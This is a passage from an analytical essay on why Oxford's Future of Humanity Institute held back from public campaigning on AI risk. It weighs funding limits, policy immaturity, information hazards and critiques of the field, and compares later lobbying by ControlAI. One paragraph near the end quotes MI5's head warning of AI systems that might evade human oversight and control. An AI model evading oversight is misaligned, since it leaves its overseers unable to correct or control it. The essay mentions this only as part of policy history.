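Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on a different subject. Insurers were relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophes, and the company wanted to know whether this could make insurers all fail together, as banks had in the financial crisis. The project produced a scoring system for such risks in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit". It took up time that a small staff could have spent on AI, though losing that time would have limited papers about AI as much as campaigns.

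### What the institute did with more money

The institute's finances improved after *Superintelligence* appeared, which allows a test of whether a lack of money had kept it from campaigning. On 1 July 2015, the University of Oxford announced a £1 million grant to FHI and its sister centre at Cambridge (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*). Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, supplied the money through the Future of Life Institute. The grant was part of a programme that gave out nearly $7 million and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, had nearly 300 applicants. In its own announcement, FHI linked its growth to Bostrom's bestseller.

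Most of the money was for a joint centre on AI strategy. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists a recommended award of $1.5 million and names Bostrom as the centre's director. According to the summary of the proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the centre would develop "policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others" and test approaches to regulation before anyone built the technology. The applicants argued that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come too late, and that work on safety strategies for superintelligence had to begin early because they might take decades to put in place.

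The summary shows that by 2015 Bostrom was willing to say publicly that governments should act on AI and that his institute would help them decide how. But grant applicants tend to promise results, so the summary is better evidence of what the centre hoped to do than of what its members already knew.

The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) reports that the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million in December 2015 for a centre in Cambridge that involved FHI. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg says the second grant was part of the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. He also says the funding was unrestricted and left the institute free to expand however it thought would do the most good.

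FHI used this freedom for research and training. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale, set up the Governance of AI Program, which eventually became the institute's largest team. In 2018 the institute started a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship scheme for doctoral students. It could also have hired a press team or a lobbyist, but Sandberg mentions neither, which suggests that lack of money was not the main obstacle to a campaign.

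University rules still constrained the institute. Appointing senior people from disciplines other than philosophy was nearly impossible, and hiring limits left much of the 2018 grant unspent. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a single small grant paid into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Dafoe's programme left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. An institute that struggled to hire senior political scientists would have had even more trouble hiring campaigners. The difficulty of making appointments therefore explains the lack of campaigning after 2015 better than a shortage of money does, although Sandberg never says that anyone at FHI wanted to hire a campaigner and failed.

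### "Mostly stalled"

Two years after the proposal promised policies, Carrick Flynn of FHI explained why there were still so few. Flynn had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. Flynn wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) for effective altruists who wanted to work on AI, and told most of them that they could not yet contribute directly, however talented they were.

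Flynn distinguished research on AI strategy from the work of putting policy into practice, which included communications, lobbying and party politics. The practical work was "mostly stalled" because the research had not advanced far enough. The research needed what Flynn called disentanglement, turning a large, confused problem into questions that ordinary researchers can answer. Few people could do this, and Flynn named Bostrom as an excellent example of someone who could.

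Flynn reported a "wide consensus" in this community that, apart from a few safe recommendations, nobody should propose concrete policies too early. It was unclear, for instance, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or hold developers strictly liable for accidents. Mistakes would be hard to reverse, because campaigners who have just won a law cannot easily ask for its opposite. Flynn added that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

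Flynn's essay is the most direct testimony about why people at FHI held back from advocacy, and it was written at the time. Brundage, Cotton-Barratt and Dafoe were among those who commented on drafts. Flynn's endnotes record several objections from reviewers, but none disputes that the consensus existed. The essay is still one person's account, and its page is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

Flynn's essay advised people to take influential jobs, especially in the American federal government, and to be ready for a large and rapid mobilisation once researchers knew what to ask for. Given this advice, Flynn is unlikely to have objected to publicity or lobbying on principle.

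Ignorance does not fully explain why the institute did not campaign, because Flynn thought three recommendations were already safe: governments should pay for safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. A campaign could have demanded all three in 2017. But one reviewer thought even this list might be controversial, and Brundage warned that agreeing on a goal does not settle how to reach it. Flynn had tentatively suggested that governments run joint research projects on neutral ground. Brundage replied that big new projects could create more opportunities for leaks and make the subject more political, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections.

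### Objections to waiting

Several readers questioned whether waiting was wise. The longest objection came from the forum user klevanoff, who accepted that the consensus existed but wanted people to question it. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and think tanks in Washington were hiring AI specialists. Officials there had paid little attention when a computer program beat the best players of the board game Go, but they noticed when Putin spoke about AI's strategic importance. In klevanoff's view, if AI strategists said nothing, governments would still make policy, with less thought behind it, and people who gave advice early would gain influence that latecomers could not easily match.

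klevanoff also argued that it mattered how policymakers first heard about AI. It would probably be better for them to meet it as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage, and whoever spoke first could do most to decide which. This reverses the usual worry about publicity and races. If officials are going to hear that AI brings power anyway, a cautious expert who stays silent leaves the introduction to someone else.

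Another reader doubted that the confusion would ever clear up, and suggested trying policies and learning from the results. A third, who had experience of the medical establishment, thought clever outsiders who theorised about it would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. If governments and companies are like that, FHI could not have learned what to recommend through more theorising in Oxford. It would have needed more people inside those institutions, which Flynn also wanted, though partly for a later stage.

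### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe wrote a first draft of a research agenda in July 2017. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an 80,000 Hours interview from before the agenda was published, describes a group of almost a dozen people. Dafoe told an effective altruism conference in 2017 that urgent research was needed and that much work would be required to "design and enact effective global AI policy", according to his summary of the talk.

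The finished document suggests that design was still at an early stage. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) writes that leaders of governments and firms "are asking for policy guidance", and then fills most of about fifty pages with questions. He divides the field into three parts: what AI can do and how fast it is improving; how governments, companies and the public will compete or cooperate; and what institutions the world would ideally build.

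Flynn quotes an earlier draft that had a fourth part, called AI policy. Dafoe compared the whole field to planning a new city, with the policy part being "crafting the actual policies" to build it. The published version keeps the comparison but drops the policy part. Dafoe may only have wanted a tidier scheme, but the change fits Flynn's report that practical policy had to wait.

Dafoe does make some recommendations. He thinks an international agency that sets safety standards for AI is "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". Stronger versions could check whether countries comply, enforce the rules or control dangerous AI directly, but he asks whether great powers would ever give up enough authority for these to work.

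FHI's proposals became more specific in later years. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and others turned the windfall clause, which Bostrom had mentioned in *Superintelligence*, into a detailed proposal. FHI's *Archived Papers* also lists proposals for a British institute for biological security in 2020 and for a new approach to managing national risks in 2021. This is roughly what we would expect if members had been waiting until they knew more, though the institute also had more staff by then.

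This explanation accounts for the lack of lobbying better than the lack of a publicity campaign. People need to know what a law should contain before they can lobby for it, but they can tell the public that AI might be dangerous without proposing a law.

### Journalists, and groups that could do the campaigning

Sandberg writes that members often worried about too much media exposure, because it took up time and attention and could start "cascades of misunderstanding". In a footnote he collects some of the headlines, including one in the *Telegraph* about a search for "three boffins to save the world from the 'AI apocalypse'" and one in the *Sun* about robotic aliens in hibernation.

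These complaints are about people misunderstanding FHI's work, not about the spread of dangerous truths. The headlines also did not keep members away from journalists. Sandberg was a regular guest in the British media, and says some of his colleagues enjoyed outreach and saw it as an academic duty. A few members may have been less keen on a campaign because they disliked attention, but that cannot explain much about an institute whose members gave so many interviews.

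FHI may also have thought that campaigning should be left to others. It aimed to find neglected subjects, show that people could make progress on them, and hand them over as they matured. Sandberg says members recognised that many worthy topics were best left to others, and he compares the institute to a greenhouse for seedlings. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of 2015, and the report for Finland's foreign ministry encouraged someone outside FHI to found an advocacy group.

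All this is consistent with a division of labour, but most of what FHI handed over was research, and it went mostly to other researchers. When FHI began turning to AI in 2011, there were few organisations it could have left a campaign to. Sandberg describes no agreement that others would do the campaigning. His chapter on the institute's failures covers university politics, poor communication with the rest of Oxford and an informal structure that the institute outgrew, but not the lack of a campaign. He therefore probably did not see campaigning as a job the institute had neglected.

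### How much the hazards explain

People at FHI discussed whether information about AI could be dangerous. Flynn's list of unresolved questions in AI strategy includes "info/attention/reputation hazards in AI-related research". In an endnote, Flynn reports hearing thoughtful people argue that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. This is the closest any member comes, in testimony, to citing fear of attention as a reason not to campaign. But Flynn calls these and similar arguments "tentative, weak, but colourable", and says that people made them to explore the possibilities and that nobody held them strongly.

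FHI's *Differential progress*, a set of undated teaching notes on the institute's website, suggests that discussing risks too early may make people defensive. It then lists how a research institute should handle information hazards as an open question. This also suggests that the institute probably had no firm rule about publishing on AI, unless it kept the rule out of its teaching.

Sandberg, Flynn and Dafoe never say that FHI withheld work on AI strategy because of information hazards. Dafoe's preface would have been an obvious place to mention any such withholding, since he warns readers there about gaps. He explains that some sentences summarise a large body of thought, that he leaves many connections unstated, and that some topics lie beyond his expertise, but he does not mention leaving anything out because it was dangerous.

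His choice of subjects for a text freely available online also suggests that he did not much fear starting a race. He quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, including the phrase about world domination. He asks whether a leading team could keep its lead by closing off its research, and what might prompt a government to take control of AI companies. He describes the attention hazard, writing that a massively funded race could start if governments or the public merely came to see AI as a source of military or economic power. He asks what might have the same effect as the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which alarmed the American public in 1957 although the government had tried to play it down.

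In the same year, FHI published Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI capabilities. Under the institute's 2013 model, this kind of information is a possible hazard, but Sandberg says Ding corrected several misconceptions about competition between the United States and China. The institute may have weighed the risk and decided the report would help.

The timing also counts against the hazard explanation. Bostrom's typology came before both the institute's turn to AI and the new money. If the theory had kept members quiet about policy, its influence must have weakened by 2015, when they proposed a centre to develop policies for governments. The success of *Superintelligence* could have weakened it, because one more paper draws little extra attention to a subject that is already famous. But that would not explain why the theory didn't stop Bostrom from publishing the book in 2014.

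One of Bostrom's hazards, the signaling hazard, does have some support as an explanation. In this case the hazard was the risk of looking like a crank. AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and Sandberg writes that FHI's members responded by publishing regularly at AI conferences, partly to make the field credible. He also remembers "sneers of derision" at many of the institute's topics. This risk is a good reason to write careful papers, but it would have existed even if talking about AI could not start a race.

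Fear of a race could still have influenced the institute without leaving any record. Flynn's consensus also dates from 2017. There is no comparable testimony from 2011 to 2013, when publicity from FHI might have made more difference because fewer people had heard the argument. In those years members presumably knew even less about what to recommend, and the pressure to write academic papers was strongest. These two reasons are enough to explain what the institute did then, so the lack of a campaign is not by itself evidence that it feared information hazards.

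## What restraint cost and what it may have prevented

Whatever its reasons, FHI did not campaign about AI, and it gave some of its advice in private. These choices may have had benefits as well as several costs, some of which people who work on AI policy have complained about. Since 2023 other organisations have publicised the same risks as widely as they could, which gives some evidence of the effects of publicity.

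### Lawmakers who had not heard the argument

Few British lawmakers knew the subject well by the mid-2020s, which suggests that papers and briefings had not been enough to inform politicians. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, began briefing them in late 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), which covers the first months, reports that about 80–85% of the members were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using programs like ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop its AI if it posed unacceptable risks.

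This was more than eight years after Cotton-Barratt testified to the House of Commons. García Martínez began by looking for members with an interest in AI, so other members may have known even less.

The lack of an earlier campaign is only one possible cause. García Martínez thinks MPs are limited mainly by time, because an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. An MP warned about superintelligence in 2012 would have had little reason to remember it for a decade, and many who were MPs in 2012 had left Parliament by 2024.

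The evidence that researchers sent to parliamentary committees may have had more effect on the specialists who read it. One contributor to an effective altruism forum suspected that years of answering official calls for evidence had done a lot to make existential risk a normal subject in Britain, and cited submissions from 2016, 2017 and 2022. The 2018 report of the House of Lords committee on AI gives this some support. It endorsed testimony from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk about cyber-security, technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a possible AI arms race, which a more cautious adviser might have left out. The committee did not go as far as recognising a risk from superintelligence.

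### Few policies were ready

Flynn had wanted research to come before advocacy, but when politicians became interested in 2023, the recommendations were still new. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It then issued a brief on what governments should do in the meantime. *FLI report policymaking in the pause*, a forum post about the brief, lists seven proposals, including outside audits, control of access to computing power, national AI agencies and legal liability for harm. Open Philanthropy also published ideas for American policy that year, such as compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which it still called tentative.

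This counts against waiting only if somebody could have worked out such policies sooner, and one example from outside FHI suggests that somebody could have. In 2019 a British policy specialist wrote a paper that applied Britain's approach to nuclear safety to AI. It proposed an independent regulator, staffed by technical experts, that would set broad goals and let each company show how it met them, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Developers would also share reports of AI systems that behaved unexpectedly.

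The paper stayed unpublished until 2022. The author explained that it had been a personal project to find out whether policy work was a good fit, that it fell short of the usual standard for policy research, and that they were not sure they had ever planned to publish it. It appeared on a day when a forum encouraged members to post unfinished drafts. The author did not mention information hazards as a reason for the delay.

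By then the author had become very cautious about two of its eight main recommendations, public money for safety research and state protection for AI companies' secrets, and saw little need for a third, the system for sharing reports. The money might speed up AI, and the protection might make a race worse. A government that had adopted the whole list in 2019 would have adopted three measures that its author soon questioned, the kind of mistake Flynn feared. But publishing a draft wouldn't have committed a government to anything, and it might have helped other people find the weak recommendations sooner. A usable plan for a regulator existed four years before politicians showed much interest in one.

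Even organisations that now campaign have not finished this work. MIRI began moving from technical research towards policy and public communication in mid-2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the "off switch" that MIRI's governance researchers want, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. The paper also lists about 400 research questions, many about how such a halt would work, and MIRI has called for a halt without waiting for the answers.

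### Reasoning that outsiders could not check

*My Updating Thoughts on AI Policy*, a LessWrong post, argues that many people who kept secrets did much more damage than they realised. Its example is a "herd stampede" over timelines, which are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. The post accepts that some secrecy is necessary but points out that science has always depended on a public record of ideas.

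The history of FHI's 2013 race model supports this, because Emery-Xu and colleagues could correct it only once it was public. If FHI had shown it only to a few officials, they might still be relying on a result that holds only under certain conditions.

Most of the institute's reasoning about AI was public, so this drawback was probably small. It applies most clearly to the arguments against wide attention that Flynn had heard. Anyone who took those arguments seriously had a reason not to publish them, so outsiders had little chance to find mistakes in them.

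### A few people deciding for everyone

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of its sister centre in Cambridge wrote one of the most thorough criticisms of the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a small and unrepresentative group has too much influence over how the world thinks about existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding ideas the "techno-utopian approach" and trace them largely to Bostrom's early papers. The approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, and strong longtermism, which can rank the far future above the present. Few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a category that includes utilitarians. In another, 90% of the members of a transhumanist association were men.

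These values affect what counts as a disaster. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but never made another major technological advance, many people would call that a success. On Bostrom's definition it would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have failed to reach its potential.

Cremer and Kemp anticipate the objection that scholars only explore ideas and do not make decisions. They answer that these scholars have sought and gained influence. For instance, existential risk appears in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and a London think tank passes the field's advice to the British government.

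Cremer and Kemp also think the field dismisses the option of stopping a dangerous technology too quickly. Bostrom and others prefer to slow some technologies and speed up others, but Cremer and Kemp ask why it would be easier to time many connected technologies precisely than to ban one. They point to the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. They note that scholars of existential risk are more willing to halt dangerous biology than AI, and suggest that this may be because AI is central to the future those scholars hope for. If so, FHI had a further reason not to campaign for a ban, since its founder did not want one.

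Cremer and Kemp object to "a homogenous group of experts attempting to directly influence powerful decision-makers", a description that fits private briefings better than journal articles. It would also fit a public campaign designed by the same few people. They want ordinary citizens to discuss policies on existential risk, for example in citizens' assemblies, and to approve them before governments act. They do not accuse anyone of keeping quiet, but their argument implies that not addressing the public had a downside, because citizens cannot discuss or approve policies on a subject nobody has told them about.

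Some defenders of the field reply that people with unusual values can specialise in one subject without doing harm, since people with other values run nearly everything else. That is a reasonable defence of a research institute, but a weaker one of advice to governments, whose decisions bind everyone. Others may worry that the public would panic or lose interest. Cremer and Kemp answer that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures. Opinion polls on AI also suggest that the public is cautious. According to García Martínez, 87% of respondents to a British poll by ControlAI and YouGov wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Respondents did not have to give anything up to agree, so the figure probably overstates what voters would sacrifice for safety.

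Cremer and Kemp also see a danger in alarming people. Governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers, and the American nuclear programme brought extreme secrecy that weakened democratic control without clearly making anyone safer. The two are especially wary of treating existential risk as a national security issue, because that can move decisions from elected politicians to military and intelligence officials.

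### What the quieter approach may have gained

In the theory of information hazards, the most important benefit of restraint is a delay in the AI race. *AI and Policy 1/3*, a post on an effective altruism forum, warns that policymakers may remember that AI is powerful but forget that it is dangerous. If FHI's low profile postponed a race by even a few years, it gave people working on safety more time.

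FHI can't have gained much time by not campaigning, because Bostrom published the argument in a bestseller in 2014, and two of the book's admirers helped to found OpenAI a year later. Silence could have kept the argument from governments only from about 2011 to 2014. There is no sign that any government began a superintelligence project in those years, but this doesn't show that silence worked, since governments might have ignored a campaign.

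There is better evidence that academic credibility was worth having. García Martínez explains that an advocate who just tells a politician that AI could cause extinction is unlikely to have the authority to convince anyone. It works better to show the politician a May 2023 statement that calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", and then the list of people who signed it. They include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. FHI's papers and conferences plausibly helped make the subject respectable enough for such people to sign, although the rapid progress of AI may have mattered more. No comparable list existed in 2012. A noisy campaign by philosophers might even have delayed one, if it had made AI researchers associate the subject with cranks.

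The institute also trained people who later worked in government and policy research. Its governance programme became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* records that its research team grew from 11 to 17 that year and that it hosted groups in both Washington and London for the first time. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at FHI, later worked for an American commission on AI and national security. Transformer names him among several people whose work led to the October 2022 export controls that restricted China's access to advanced chips.

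People disagree about whether the chip controls were a benefit. They may have slowed the development of dangerous AI in China, but they also gave China a reason to believe that the United States was racing. According to Transformer, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the term to *Superintelligence*. This shows that the idea could reach Washington without a public campaign, though not that Matheny or anyone else from FHI brought it there. A government that hears the idea from advisers may act on it before voters can object.

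### What happened when others campaigned

The pause letter of March 2023 failed in its immediate aim, since no leading laboratory stopped training for six months. But a good deal of official activity followed the letter and the extinction statement in May. In November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and other governments signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI. President Biden issued an executive order that required AI companies to report some basic safety information. No one can say how much of this the two statements caused, because ChatGPT had already made AI daily news.

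The new attention also had critics. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments were preparing for hypothetical systems while laws on labour and surveillance fell behind. A campaign in 2012 would have faced a stronger version of this objection, because the systems it warned about were even further away.

ControlAI has published more detailed results. It asks lawmakers to support a public statement that mentions the risk of extinction, says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) updates the figures to February 2026, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives later ones.

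| Date | Meetings held | Lawmakers who supported the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Briefings for more than 70 lawmakers | About one in three of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, plus follow-ups | More than 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 | 125 |

One in three of the first 70 is about 23 people, so ControlAI gained roughly 75 supporters from about 70 new briefings between May 2025 and February 2026. That rate would be implausible if each supporter needed a separate meeting. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win and that the campaign began to spread by itself after 40 or 50, as members introduced colleagues and constituents wrote to their MPs. Some lawmakers briefed in the early months may also have signed later.

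Before the campaign began, several MPs and staff told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", which proved wrong, at least in Britain in 2025. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, including one debate on an international moratorium. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea also credits the group with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat (Fortune, 2026).

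Signing a statement is easier than passing a law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, but it was a private member's bill without government backing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI's own staff also reported most of these results, and they have an interest in showing that their method works. García Martínez acknowledges other causes, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Lawmakers were also hearing warnings from elsewhere. A House of Lords Library briefing, prepared for a question to the government, quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, on AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control".

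These lawmakers heard that superintelligence could be extremely powerful, and those who took a public position asked for limits on it. That is some evidence against the fear that politicians remember only the power, but it is limited because ControlAI asked them to do so, and an ordinary member of a parliament cannot start a national AI programme. The campaign also presents superintelligence as a threat to national security, an approach that worried Cremer and Kemp. Security officials in a country with more chips and a larger budget might decide that the best protection is to build superintelligence first.

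### Governments have regulated and raced

Government attention has led to both regulation and racing to develop AI, sometimes in the same country. After its own AI summit, Britain declined to support the declaration from the next big AI meeting, held in Paris in early 2025. In February 2026, ControlAI was still asking the British government to deliver the binding rules it had promised.

The United States changed course more sharply. According to Lawfare, President Trump rescinded Biden's safety-reporting rules soon after taking office in 2025. Six months later the White House published a plan, "Winning the Race", which opens by stating that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Members of Congress used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", as well as senators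 from both parties who wanted to beat China.

Meanwhile, California passed an AI safety law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will also require independent audits.

Talk of an AI race with China began before the campaigns of 2023. According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulation could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents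 of an earlier California safety bill told voters that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

In a 2025 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator and a co-author of the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, calls the race story the "most dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that the real race to general AI is between companies, most of them American, and that many who promote the story of a race between nations profit from it.

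There is good evidence for part of this. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention general AI or superintelligence, but its article draws on another paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build general AI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring how to develop it. The claim that China is not racing may also become less true with time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel forced to race if the story of a race becomes widely believed.

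If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about who promoted the story, FHI's decision not to campaign did little to prevent it, because companies had commercial reasons to talk about China whatever FHI said. The decision may even have helped the companies, since many officials first heard about advanced AI as a contest with China, as klevanoff had feared in 2017. But FHI could hardly have matched the companies' resources. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, several times the number of people FHI employed at its peak.

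### Why this does not settle the case of 2012

A campaign in 2012 would have lacked everything that helped the later ones. ChatGPT was ten years away, so politicians could not try the technology. Leading AI scientists had not signed any statements, and most would probably have told a journalist that the idea was silly. ControlAI struggled to win its first ten supporters even with Nobel laureates on its side, so a campaign by FHI's handful of researchers would most likely have achieved very little.

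Less likely outcomes could still matter more. Early supporters might have brought in others, as they did for ControlAI, so that governments had a regulator ready when the technology arrived. Or a defence ministry might have taken an interest years earlier. We can't judge from the later campaigns which was more probable, because they took place when companies were already racing and governments already knew that AI mattered. They also drew on arguments that FHI and a few others had spent more than a decade developing, so their success is partly a result of the quieter approach.

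The nearest thing to a direct test came in 2014, when the British government published Beckstead and Ord's sentence about a decisive strategic advantage in a volume for policymakers. There is no sign that the sentence led Britain to start a superintelligence project or to regulate one. One sentence in a long volume is much weaker than a campaign, but this suggests that officials in those years were more likely to ignore a warning about superintelligence than to misuse it.
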